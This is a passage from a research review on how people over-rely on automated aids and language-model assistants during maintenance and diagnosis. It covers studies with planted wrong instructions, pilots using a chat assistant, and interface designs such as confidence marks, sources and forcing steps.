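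These results fit saving effort better than deference to authority as an explanation, if effort includes attention as well as clicks. Only one of the 11 people in the second experiment knowingly followed the machine when the readings contradicted it. Neither experiment rules out that authority matters earlier, by convincing people that a quick glance is enough.

The second experiment also varied students' earlier experience with the aid. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one earlier failure. The number of correct diagnoses before the mistake made no clear difference. Six of 44 students accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and five of 44 did after 20. However, 20 diagnoses in an afternoon is much less experience than a technician would get in a year of work.

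After an early failure, students' trust in the aid dropped, then slowly recovered as it got the next faults right. Their checking stayed high even as their trust recovered, with an average verification score of 97.4%, compared with 92.0% for students who hadn't seen a failure.

### When the aid does more of the work

In the first AutoCAMS experiment, people accepted the wrong diagnosis about as often whether the aid only named the fault or also carried out the repair. With 14 people in each group, only a very large difference would have shown up.

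Other research suggests that the amount of automation does matter. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) draws on a meta-analysis in which more extensive automation improved routine performance but made performance worse when the automation failed.

In one of his examples, people steered a simulated robotic arm by hand, followed a guidance line on the screen, or let an autopilot follow the line. After six correct trials, the system received wrong coordinates, and the line led the arm toward a table. The autopilot gave the best results when the coordinates were right and the worst when they were wrong. The guidance line alone helped in normal use and did little harm when it failed.

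The two results may be compatible. All three AutoCAMS aids gave the same diagnosis, and the extra automation only took over work that came after the user had accepted it. The autopilot took over the steering, and steering would have kept people watching the arm. If this explanation is right, an assistant that adds repair steps to its diagnosis isn't necessarily more dangerous than one that only gives the diagnosis, but one that resets the controller by itself might be, because a technician doing the reset would have been looking at the machine.

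How an aid fails also affects how accurately people work. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, let people get used to a perfect aid in a process-control simulation. Then, without warning, the aid gave either a wrong diagnosis or none. People who got no diagnosis took longer and were somewhat less accurate. A wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more.

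In earlier comparisons, people expected one kind of failure more than the other, which made the results hard to interpret. In this study, both were unexpected. Wickens and colleagues recommend that an aid show when its confidence is lower. Their result also gives buyers a reason to prefer a language model that declines to answer when it lacks the information.

### Wrong advice at five in the morning

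Much maintenance happens at night, when one would expect tired people to rely more on an aid. The Berlin laboratory that ran the AutoCAMS experiments tested this with 32 engineering students. Each worked one session during the day and another from 4 to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave its first wrong diagnosis during the day session for half of the students and during the night session for the rest.

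Seven of 16 students accepted the wrong recommendation by day, but only one of 16 did at night. A difference that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The sleepy students at night also checked more, with an average verification score of 97% compared with 92% by day, and spent about three seconds longer on each diagnosis.

The researchers suggest that the students knew they were impaired and compensated for it. In doing so, they found the work more effortful and responded more slowly to a secondary task. When the aid was switched off at the end of the night, those who had used the more automated version had more trouble diagnosing faults.

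The experiment does not establish that night shifts are safe. It tested the performance of young volunteers on a single bad night, when they had nothing else to do. A technician on his fourth night shift of the week may have no effort to spare, and the secondary tasks that suffer may include the ones that keep him safe.

People also went wrong differently in this experiment than in the earlier ones. The seven who accepted the wrong diagnosis during the day had opened, on average, only 61.5% of the readings needed for that fault, while the nine who caught it had opened all of them. People do sometimes look at the needed readings and still miss the error, but this is not always the main problem, and with groups this small, its share of the errors is uncertain.

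### What changes at the machine

An AutoCAMS user can check a diagnosis in seconds without getting up, but a technician may have to walk to the other end of the line, find a ladder or take off a guard. In Wickens's model of where people look, effort makes them less likely to look. The AutoCAMS students already skipped the checks that required doing something to the plant, such as closing a valve to see whether the pressure holds, and those are the checks most like a technician's. Verification scores above 90% are therefore probably much higher than an employer would find on a factory floor.

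Technicians also can't always tell which checks are needed. AutoCAMS has nine possible faults, and its users had learned how to recognize every one. A real machine has many possible faults, and nobody has written down which readings would confirm or rule out each one. Technicians often ask the assistant because they don't know, and a gauge that contradicts the answer may be broken.

A technician on the job can use senses that a simulation may leave out. If the assistant wrongly reports that a bearing is seized or a pump is dry, he may feel the bearing turn freely or find the pump full once he starts work, even if he hadn't planned to check. But he may still follow the wrong advice. Pilots in a simulator have followed wrong advice about icing even when the feel of the aircraft contradicted it.

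A technician can also discover an error during the work, before it causes damage. If the assistant describes the wrong variant, a bolt may not be in the location given in step three, and he has a reason to stop. How much this protects him depends on which step reveals the mistake. The P-200B pump matches the instructions until he loosens the seal plate.

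## Experiments with language models that guide hands-on work

The aids in the older experiments gave one alarm or one diagnosis at a time, and people either acted on it or didn't. With a conversational assistant, a technician can follow four steps and skip the fifth, or ask the assistant whether it is sure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) warns that conversational, text-based output complicates the usual ways of measuring overreliance. According to *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), earlier research didn't directly test whether trust makes people check less in open-ended chatbot use. People may check answers out of habit, however much they trust the tool.

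An assistant's error rate depends on whether an answer is counted as a single step or a whole procedure. If it gets each step right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a 16-step procedure without error only 72% of the time.

Some experiments on AI guidance for physical tasks measure speed or users' ratings rather than overreliance. *Guided Reality* (2025) gave everyone the same pre-generated seven-step plan for a given task and recorded completion times and ratings. In *RegulAR* (2026), people worked in a campus kitchen with instructions in a headset, then rated their workload, confidence and awareness of errors. These measures can show whether guidance is quick and pleasant to use, but to measure overreliance, researchers have to know which instructions were wrong and observe what people did with them.

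### A mixing rig with three wrong instructions

In *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*, Rejc (2026) studied 18 people using a laboratory rig that imitates an industrial machine. The rig has six vessels, temperature and pH sensors, and a panel of pump switches. Participants wore an augmented-reality headset, which lays text and markers over the wearer's view of real equipment. They could ask a language-model assistant questions aloud and get answers in speech and text. They could also read a correct manual in the headset.

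After a training session, participants did three mixing jobs in a fixed order. The first had 16 substeps. Rejc altered the assistant's copy of the manual so that the assistant gave wrong guidance on three of them, and told participants only at the end of the session. The manual in the headset stayed correct, and the relevant page, with its picture, appeared next to the chat window. In the other two jobs, the assistant's guidance was correct.

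| The manual | The assistant's altered copy |
|---|---|
| Red water in the smaller vessel, plain water in the larger | Red water in the smaller vessel, plain water in the smaller |
| Put the lid on, then insert the sensors | Insert the sensors, then put the lid on |
| Pump the plain water with switch 4 | Pump the plain water with switch 3 |

The instruction about the vessels contradicts itself, so a careful reader had a reason to stop. The wrong switch number is more like a wrong torque value, because nothing in the sentence shows that it is wrong.

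Eleven of the 18 people followed at least one wrong instruction. On average, people followed 1.17 of the three wrong instructions, an overreliance rate of 39%, but individuals differed widely. The right-hand column below shows roughly what chance would produce if everyone had the same 39% probability of following each wrong instruction.

| Wrong instructions followed | People | Expected by chance |
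|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 4 |
| One | 5 | 8 |
| Two | 2 | 5 |
| All three | 4 | 1 |

More people than expected followed all three or none. With 18 people, this is only weak evidence that some checked habitually and others hardly at all.

In Rejc's experiment, the assistant gave its first wrong instruction in the first step of the first job, and 44% of participants followed it, compared with 33% for the last wrong instruction. The aid in the AutoCAMS experiment had given 18 correct diagnoses before its mistake. Rejc's participants had only the training session to judge the assistant by, so a long run of good answers can't explain why they followed it. They were also new to the rig and had little knowledge they could use to check the instructions.

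### Trust before and after the errors

Participants rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5 before the first job and after each one.

| Average trust | Before | After job 1 | After job 2 | After job 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed no wrong instruction (7 people) | 2.98 | 2.17 | 2.19 | 2.17 |
| Followed at least one (11 people) | 3.14 | 2.92 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

Rejc concludes that people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its wrong instructions. Each additional point of trust, measured after the first job, was associated with following 2.22 times as many of them (95% interval 1.21 to 4.08).

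It seems more likely that participants lost trust because they caught errors than that trust made them miss errors. Rejc used trust ratings from after the first job, when participants had already encountered the errors. Those who had caught a wrong instruction therefore had a good reason to give a lower rating, which those who had missed all three lacked. The two groups' ratings differed by only 0.16 points before the job, compared with 0.75 afterward.

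The ratings are inconclusive. Answers to the six items in the first questionnaire were not very consistent, which could have hidden a real difference in initial trust. The steeper fall among people who followed no wrong instruction could also be due to chance (p = 0.13).

Some participants may have relied on the assistant because they found the rig difficult, even if they didn't trust it much. Those who followed wrong instructions completed 69% of the first job's substeps correctly, compared with 94% for the others. If each wrong instruction they followed spoiled one substep, that would explain only about 12 points of the 25-point gap. They also did worse on the two later jobs, when the guidance had no errors, at 89% against 96% and then 77% against 88%.

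Rejc also tested whether seven factors together, including trust, workload and familiarity with AI, predicted how many wrong instructions people followed. None was a statistically significant predictor, but seven predictors are far too many for a sample of 18 people. Each additional point of trust was associated with an estimated 4.11 times as many wrong instructions followed. The 95% interval ran from 0.79 to 21.43, so the data fit anything from a slight decrease to a very large increase.

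An employer could easily misread a similar pattern in a staff survey. If the technicians who trust the assistant most also follow its bad advice most often, lowering their trust won't necessarily help. The others may trust it less because they are better at spotting its mistakes.

Trust stayed flat through 34 further substeps of correct guidance, whereas it recovered after a failure in Lee and Moray's plant study and the AutoCAMS experiments. Rejc's sessions lasted at most 90 minutes, which may have been too short for trust to recover. The questionnaire also included an item on whether people could count on the AI "to be correct all the time", and nobody who had caught an error should have agreed with that again. The third job may have hindered recovery further, because Rejc deliberately set up the rig differently from the instructions, and participants could easily have taken the mismatch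 for another mistake by the assistant.

An earlier experiment with the same rig gives a rough comparison. Eighteen other people used the assistant without planted errors, and their trust after the first job averaged 3.51, compared with 2.63 in the experiment with errors. But their trust was also higher at the start (3.48 compared with 3.08), so the errors probably account for only about half of the gap after the first job.

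### Time spent on the correct manual

The headset recorded where people looked. The time they spent looking at the manual during the first job was not detectably correlated with the number of wrong instructions they followed (−0.10, p = 0.71). People who followed at least one wrong instruction looked at the manual for 5.6 minutes on average, and people who followed none looked at it for 4.8 minutes.

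This would fit the AutoCAMS experiments, in which participants looked at information without taking it in, but total time is a crude measure of checking. A confused person may spend minutes on the wrong page, while someone else needs five seconds to compare a switch number. Rejc's 39% also combines cases where people followed an instruction without checking the manual with cases where they checked it and went ahead anyway.

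People seem to have used the manual more when the guidance was faulty. The 18 participants spent an average of 5.3 minutes using it on the first job, compared with 2.5 minutes in the experiment without errors. This is weak evidence because the two experiments had different participants, but it suggests that many people noticed something was wrong even if they didn't find every error.

People who trusted the AI more tended to look less at the manual and more at the chat window. Both correlations were modest, about 0.3 in size, and came from pooling all three jobs, which counts each person three times. Within the first job, which contained the errors, neither correlation was statistically significant.

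Rejc recruited participants through mailing lists and social media, not from a maintenance workforce. They were 20 to 42 years old and fairly familiar with AI, and their worst possible mistake was to mix colored water incorrectly. A short paper accepted for the 2026 ACM Conference on Conversational User Interfaces is based on the same experiment, so the paper and the thesis count as one piece of evidence.

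### Two voices in a pharmaceutical plant

In May 2025, researchers at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, asked expert operators at a pharmaceutical manufacturer to carry out short maintenance tasks with spoken instructions from a language model. *AI Personas in Highly Regulated Environments* (Vasiliu and Guarese, 2026) describes the two personas they gave the model. One spoke like an experienced colleague and offered encouragement. The other spoke as the machine under repair, in the first person and in short commands.

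Operators rated how safe they felt giving the assistant information, how reliable its information was, and how much they relied on their own judgment. None of these ratings differed significantly between the personas. But in their comments, operators called the colleague persona "friendly" and "calm" and the machine "cold" or even "aggressive". They also seemed to second-guess the machine more, and one became angry with it and then "defiant".

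Vasiliu and Guarese suggest that a little of this friction might counteract overreliance, but second-guessing helps only if people do it more when the instructions are wrong. An operator who doubts everything because the voice annoys him will reject good steps along with bad ones. The experiment couldn't test whether participants doubted wrong instructions more, because the researchers planted no errors in the predefined instructions. The machine persona also made checking harder, because its instructions came faster and participants said they had little time to reflect.

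The researchers also ran a small behavioral test. At the start of every task, each operator received a "secure password" for the experiment, and the assistant later asked for it. Nobody had told the operators whether to reveal it, and nearly all of them said it aloud.

Vasiliu and Guarese call this "reflexive compliance" and suggest it may come from trust in tools the company has approved. They say they included the test out of curiosity, not as a validated measure of trust. It still shows that people will readily grant an unusual request from an assistant at work, which a questionnaire may not reveal.

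This result doesn't show that operators who gave up the password would also follow a wrong maintenance step. Giving it up may have been sensible, because the password protected nothing outside the experiment and an operator could reasonably assume that the researchers had provided it for the assistant to request. Trusting an assistant with a secret is also different from trusting its knowledge of valves.

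The test also had no comparison condition. Operators might have revealed the password just as readily to a researcher or an unapproved app, in which case company approval would not explain why they complied. Because nearly everyone complied, the result can't distinguish careful operators from careless ones, or one persona from the other. Vasiliu and Guarese propose better tests, such as making people choose between the assistant's guidance and their own judgment. They also warn that tests like these can turn into surveillance of employees.

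### What factory staff worry about

Kernan Freire, He and colleagues (2024), in *Factory Operators’ Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing*, collected 251 comments from about 40 people, mostly operators and managers, over two years at two detergent factories. The researchers tested several assistants. A researcher operated the first one, either secretly or openly, and the last one used GPT-3.5 to answer questions using factory documents and operators' problem reports.

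A manager warned that with inadequate answers "you risk safety". Operators talked more about outdated information. One said that a system nobody keeps updated "becomes useless", and another said his factory's standard work instructions dated from 2003 or 2004 and were still in Excel.

Rejc's participants had a manual that was always right, which many workplaces can't provide. Outdated instructions can make a correct AI answer look wrong, and technicians can't use them to catch a wrong answer that the assistant took from them.

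One experienced operator doubted that colleagues' solutions would work in other situations at all, because crews constantly adjust to the product and the state of the line. An accurate report of what worked for one detergent can be bad advice for one that foams more. Similarly, the assistant in the pump-seal example accurately reported a procedure for the wrong pump.

Operators also described how checks can fail when people consider them pointless. Crews were supposed to turn over a card after each routine maintenance task, but one operator said they often turned the card without doing the task. Technicians could just as easily press a compulsory "I have checked the manual" button without checking the manual.

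These comments show what staff expected to go wrong, but not how they would act on a wrong answer. Most trials of the later assistants lasted 15 to 30 minutes. Factory management had started the project, so some operators may have been careful about what they said.

The survey in *Trust in AI in commercial aviation maintenance* suggests that aviation staff don't especially trust AI either. Of 102 respondents, 36% were technicians and 33% were managers. For help with maintenance tasks, 37% trusted AI, 42% were neutral and about 20% didn't trust it. About 29% would let an AI agent decide without them. The questions covered AI in general, including engine monitoring and predictive maintenance, so they don't measure trust in a chat assistant. Moderate trust also doesn't offer much protection against wrong answers, since Rejc's participants started near the middle of the trust scale and most of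 them still followed a wrong instruction.

### Pilots with a chat assistant

Skilled people can also run into trouble when they use a language model. In *A Pilot Study* (2025), Arnold, Robertson and colleagues tested 23 pilots in flight simulator scenarios modeled on real accidents. The pilots had to take off from a mountain airport in a fully loaded small plane on a very hot day. Some had a voice assistant based on Claude 3 Opus that could retrieve information from aircraft manuals and other aviation material. The others had LISA, a system the researchers built to monitor the flight and give short warnings without being asked.

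On the first flight, a faulty engine reached only 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650, so the right decision was to abandon the takeoff. None of the pilots with the chat assistant did so, while 80% of those with LISA did. On the second flight, with a sound engine, 36% of the chat group cleared the mountains, compared with everyone in the LISA group. Arnold and colleagues report that the chat assistant led directly to two crashes, which they attribute to false statements from the language model.

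The other crashes are weaker evidence of overreliance. Pilots were free to ignore the assistant, and no group flew without help, so the experiment can't show whether the chat assistant made pilots worse overall. The comparison also favored LISA, which drew on past accident reports and was tested on scenarios based on past accidents.

Part of the difference may come from who has to start the conversation. A pilot who hasn't noticed the low engine speed won't ask about it, just as a technician who doesn't know that a P-200B pump holds pressure won't ask how to release it. Current models may make fewer false statements than Claude 3 Opus, but even a model that makes none can fail to mention a hazard if nobody asks.

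### From these participants to technicians

*A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search* (2025) tested a search tool with the most relevant participants of any study here, ten licensed aircraft maintenance technicians, who searched English manuals in English and Korean. By design, the tool's language model ranks the search results but never receives or generates procedure text. Technicians can still open the wrong task, but they have no AI-written steps to follow.

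| Study | Participants | Wrong guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Rejc | 18 people new to the rig | Three planted errors |
| Arnold and colleagues | 23 pilots | The model's own errors |
| Vasiliu and Guarese | Expert plant operators | None planted |
| Kernan Freire and colleagues | About 40 factory staff | None planted |
| *A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search* | 10 licensed aircraft technicians | No AI-written steps |

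None of these studies gave working technicians wrong repair steps and counted how many they followed. Rejc's experiment comes closest. It shows that people can follow a plausible wrong step from a language model with the correct page in view, but it doesn't provide a rate for technicians. Even for people like Rejc's participants facing the same three errors, the share who would follow at least one could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 83%.

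The rate for technicians could be higher or lower. They know what a pump should do, and their mistakes can have worse consequences than spilled colored water. But they may also have other jobs waiting and a manual in another building, while Rejc's participants had theirs within view.

Rejc's result probably applies most to technicians doing a job for the first time, like the Ford mechanics pulling their first Super Duty engine. Experience should help more on familiar jobs, though it didn't keep Mosier's pilots from being misled by a false fire warning.

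A useful experiment with technicians would need to be much larger than any of these. Suppose technicians follow 40% of the wrong steps from one version of an assistant and 20% from another. If each technician meets one wrong step, researchers would need roughly 80 technicians per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

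## Interface choices that change whether technicians verify

An interface can leave a decision to technicians or make it for them. It can also show how uncertain an answer is, put the evidence next to it, or withhold the next step until they have looked at the machine. Most experiments on these choices used pilots, students or paid online participants, so it is partly guesswork how much each choice would change a technician's behavior.

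### How much the aid decides

An assistant leaves the technician less to decide when it names a likely fault than when it only shows a pump's pressure history, and less still when it tells the technician which part to replace.

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, compared three such levels by having 30 airline pilots reroute flights around bad weather. In the first version, pilots sketched their own routes and the computer worked out the fuel and time. In the second, they could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them. The third version also proposed a route by itself as soon as it detected a problem.

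For a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer treated the weather forecast as certain and proposed a poor route between two severe storms that might merge. One of ten pilots chose that route when they could only sketch their own, three of ten when they could ask the computer for one, and four of ten when the computer proposed it unasked. Smith, McCoy and colleagues write in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that one design "caused four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan. That claim is too strong for groups of ten, because a difference between one and four would arise by chance about 30% of the time.

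The reasoning the pilots spoke aloud is more informative than the count. Nine of the ten who got the automatic proposal worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the ten who could only sketch, so they didn't accept the proposal blindly. But several of them drew a western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence near its end, and fell back on the computer's eastern route without examining it as closely. One said afterward that he would have preferred the western route. A technician could easily reject his own diagnosis over one objection in the same way, then accept the assistant's because it is the only one left.

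Leaving more to the pilots sometimes led to worse routes. On another flight, where the computer's route was good, four of the ten pilots who sketched their routes chose a detour that burned about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group hadn't looked at the wind map. Of the 20 pilots who could get routes from the computer, 19 chose the better route.

In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested advice about ice on an aircraft, which can cause a stall (a loss of lift from the wings). Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that showed them what to do about it. Pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots with no aid when the advice was correct, and worse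 when it was wrong.

Wrong advice did more harm on the command display than on the status display, and more harm when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder therefore suggested status displays for any aid that isn't perfectly reliable. A follow-up study didn't reproduce the difference between the displays, so the original result is a weak reason to choose one over the other.

A newer idea is to withhold the recommendation and have the software comment on the user's own hypotheses. *Can Less Be More?* (De Vries, Franke and Schrills, 2025) tested this with 11 doctors and 10 medical students who had to diagnose and treat broken forearms in children. One version of the software recommended a single diagnosis and treatment, and the other gave feedback on whatever the user proposed. When the software was wrong, the doctors did slightly better with feedback, while the students did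 better with the recommendation. With 21 people, that pattern could easily be chance (p = 0.21). If it is real, an interface that leaves the most to the user would help apprentices least, even though they are the people many employers buy the assistant for.

For fault-finding, a compromise is to list two or three possible faults with the reading that would tell them apart. "Worn pump or clogged filter: check the pressure drop across the filter" gives an apprentice somewhere to start and prompts him to check a gauge before he orders a pump. When the first fault listed is the right one, the check adds a few minutes to the job.

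### Confidence shown for each answer

Technicians could use a confidence figure for each answer to decide which answers to check, if the figure is lower when the answer is more likely to be wrong. They can't use an overall accuracy figure this way because it doesn't distinguish one answer from another.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 simulated approaches with an icing aid. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw continual updates of its confidence. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. That last result may matter most in maintenance, where many errors are discovered halfway through a job. A technician who knows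 that an answer was doubtful should be more willing to stop when a bolt isn't in the place described.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and marks 20 as doubtful. The technician checks only those 20, and checking a wrong answer reveals the error 80% of the time. The number of errors caught then depends on how well the assistant's confidence figure picks out the wrong answers.

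| | Marks track the errors | Marks are random |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers among the 20 marked | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong answers caught | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| Wrong answers that slip through | 3.6 | 8.4 |

With random marks, a technician does as much checking as before but catches a quarter as many errors. He may be worse off than with no marks if he is less careful when a mark is missing.

Software can estimate a language model's confidence from how well the retrieved page matches the question, how probable the model's words were, or how often repeated answers agree. All three measures could have been high for the invented pump-seal question even though the answer was for the wrong pump, because the P-200A page matched the question closely and gave a clear procedure to summarize.

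People may also ignore an AI's confidence figure. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had people decide which ingredient to replace in photographed meals to cut carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI. One version also showed the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was low. People who saw the percentage did not do significantly better than people who got only the suggestion and explanation.

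Later work with language models is mixed as well. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reviews several experiments that highlighted the uncertain parts of an answer or put the doubt into words, as in "I'm not sure, but". Only some kinds helped people rely on the right answers. A vendor that adds such phrases therefore needs to test its own wording, particularly on wrong answers. If a phrase appears on every answer, technicians can't use it to judge which answers are more likely to be wrong.

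### The source next to the answer

Kim and colleagues also ran the most useful experiment on sources. They gave 308 American adults eight hard factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictitious AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three sources, some with both and some with neither. Participants could open the sources but were asked not to search the internet.

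| What came with the answer | Wrong answers followed | Right answers followed | Time spent when the answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% | 0.89 min |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% | 1.05 min |
| Sources | 68.2% | 73.4% | 1.39 min |
| Explanation and sources | 76.9% | 79.9% | 1.44 min |

The percentages for wrong answers are high partly because Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people get wrong unaided, so some participants would have given the same wrong answer without Theta. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative. When answers included sources, participants followed ten percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and six points more of the right ones, but spent half a minute longer on each wrong answer and about 11 seconds longer on each right one.

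A maintenance assistant normally writes out steps and adds a link, which is closest to the bottom row, where sources helped less. Adding sources to an explained answer lowered the rate at which people followed wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%, which is hardly better than the rate for a bare answer.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, even people who opened a source got the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. People who open sources may be more careful anyway, so the sources may not explain the whole gap. Sources also made people more confident in their answers, even when Theta was wrong.

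An interface can show the source passage beside the answer so that technicians don't have to click to see it. Rejc's participants had the whole correct manual page next to the chat window and still followed 39% of the wrong instructions. With a whole page next to seven steps, the technician has to find the matching lines while his hands are dirty. Checking would be quicker if the interface put each line of the manual directly under the step that came from it, with torque values, switch numbers and part codes in bold in both. The technician could then compare "switch 3" with "switch 4" in a second or two.

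Ordinary software should insert warnings word for word from the manual, so that the model can't shorten or omit them. Quoting the manual makes the answer longer. Seven steps that fit on one phone screen may now take three screens, and a technician who always scrolls past the manual's text gains nothing from it. None of this helps when the passage comes from the wrong manual, because the step and the manual text beneath it will still agree.

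### Explanations that are easy to check

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people followed both correct and incorrect answers more often when the answers came with explanations. An explanation of why a seal has failed will probably have the same effect on technicians, because those who can't judge the explanation will take its detail as a sign of competence.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that explanations fail to reduce overreliance when checking them is as much work as doing the task. To test this, they asked participants which of four exits led out of a maze, with an AI suggesting the correct exit 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

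In small and medium mazes, the highlighting made no clear difference. In the largest ones, where solving the maze by hand was slow, people who saw the highlighted route followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the suggested exit. A written version of the same route ("left, up, right, up"), which the reader had to trace through the maze word by word, didn't help at all.

The result supports the idea that people check an answer when checking takes little effort. It also suggests that the usual chat answer, with its explanation in a paragraph, does little to encourage checking. A diagram of the pump with the bleed valve circled is closer to the highlighted maze, because a technician can compare it with the pump and see whether the valve is there.

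In a last variation, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. With so few people, the true share who would follow one could still be as high as 18%. A more basic objection is that software that can detect the crossing could correct the suggestion without involving anyone. The blue line is a good model for errors that software can detect but not repair, such as a model code on the plate that doesn't appear on the manual's list. For errors that software can't detect, the highlighted route is the better comparison, but it worked less well. It also relied on explanations that always exposed the mistake, which a language model's explanations often don't.

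### Contradictions, and asking the assistant again

Some of Theta's wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted themselves. One put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still followed the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations had contradictions, and Kim and colleagues had not planted them, so something else about those three questions may explain part of the gap.

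Software could do some of this reading for technicians by having the model answer the same question twice and marking any step or number that differs. That should expose many invented values, because a model that makes up a torque figure may well produce a different one the second time. It won't expose an error that comes from the retrieved page, because both answers will repeat it. It also requires a second run of the model and will raise a few false alarms when the two answers differ only in wording.

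Technicians can also ask the AI again themselves, and many probably do. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer three questions each with ChatGPT, then had them try again with follow-up requests, such as asking why the answer might be wrong. People kept the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Asking "Are you sure?" may therefore make technicians more confident without making them better informed. Opening sources helped more. In seven of the 11 cases where someone reached the right answer despite a wrong one from ChatGPT, they had checked a source.

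### Making the technician do something first

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that interrupts people so that they think before accepting an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose. It also warns that too much interruption can raise mental load and lower performance.

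In their meal experiment, Buçinca and colleagues tried three such steps. Some people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, some had to make their own choice first and could then change it, and others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time, and when it was wrong, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates.

The three steps together reduced the share of people who picked the AI's wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%. On the same questions, 27% of people with a forced step picked the right ingredient, compared with 8% of people who saw the suggestion immediately. People who had no AI got 49% right, so the forced steps recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions.

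Forced steps did not improve accuracy over the whole set of questions, where the two groups got 57% and 56% right. People with a forced step did better when the AI was wrong, so they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The averages imply that they got roughly 67% of those questions right, compared with roughly 72% for people without the step. These effects balance out in a quiz about meals, but the forced step is worthwhile in maintenance, where following a wrong answer usually does more harm than rejecting a right one.

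People rated the versions with forced steps as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). People who enjoy effortful thinking also trusted and liked these versions less. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that they nonetheless got most of the benefit, but the figures support this only weakly. With forced steps, the rate of following wrong suggestions fell from 77% to 57% among people who enjoy such thinking and from 50% to 37% among the rest. The second drop wasn't statistically significant, but it was not much smaller than the first.

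None of the three steps was significantly better than the others, so the choice can depend on how much time each takes and how well it suits the task. A 30-second wait on each of 20 questions adds ten minutes to a shift, and a technician may spend that time reading messages. Having technicians enter their own diagnosis first suits fault-finding, because an experienced mechanic usually suspects a cause and can enter it in a few seconds. It also records the initial diagnosis that Schemmer's measures of reliance require. It doesn't suit a question like "How do I replace the seal?", where the mechanic has no answer of his own to enter. An apprentice asked for a diagnosis may just type "don't know".

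Whichever verification step a plant picks, the plant should require it only on jobs where an error is expensive. Technicians who have to justify themselves before they can look up the part number of a plastic cover will find a way around the whole system. Buçinca and colleagues suggest something similar, with software that interrupts people only in the small share of cases where the interruption is predicted to improve the decision.

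### When the assistant should decline

An assistant that has no page for the P-200B can say so and stop. In Wickens and colleagues' process-control study, people did better with no diagnosis than with a wrong one, which is a reason to prefer this over guessing. But an assistant that refuses too often sends technicians to the manual for questions it would have answered correctly.

A rough calculation shows how the balance depends on the job. Suppose a right answer saves *s* compared with using the manual, a wrong answer that the technician follows costs *L*, and he follows a share *f* of wrong answers. Showing the answer is worthwhile only if the chance *e* that it is wrong is below

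*s* ÷ (*s* + *f* × *L*)

If the saving is 15 minutes, or 12.50 euros, and *f* is 40%, about the rate in Rejc's experiment, the limit for the 50-euro plastic cover is 38%, so even a poor answer is worth showing. For the 20,000-euro gearbox, the limit is 0.16%, or about one wrong answer in 640. By the rule of three, a vendor would need about 1,900 right answers in a row about gearboxes to demonstrate an error rate that low.

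A single confidence threshold for all questions will therefore be too strict for covers or too lax for gearboxes. On expensive jobs, the assistant can find and show the manual page without adding machine-written steps, as webAI's pages-only mode does. The technician loses the summary but keeps most of the time saved on searching.

IBM's Condition Insight refuses to assess a machine when it has too little data, labeling the machine "Not Enough Data" and listing what is missing. Adding explicit rules to the model's instructions also cut the average number of findings per machine from 4.9 to about 3.2. O'Donncha and colleagues report that staff who overruled the system mostly did so because they had local knowledge or knew of an upcoming change. The researchers didn't measure whether anyone collected the missing data after seeing the label.

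It is unclear whether a technician who gets a refusal will fetch the manual or reword the question until the assistant answers. A refusal that names the missing fact is harder to get around by rewording. For example, "I need the letter after P-200 on the pump's plate" tells him what to check at the machine, which takes less time than guessing at a better question.

### The pump-seal question on a better screen

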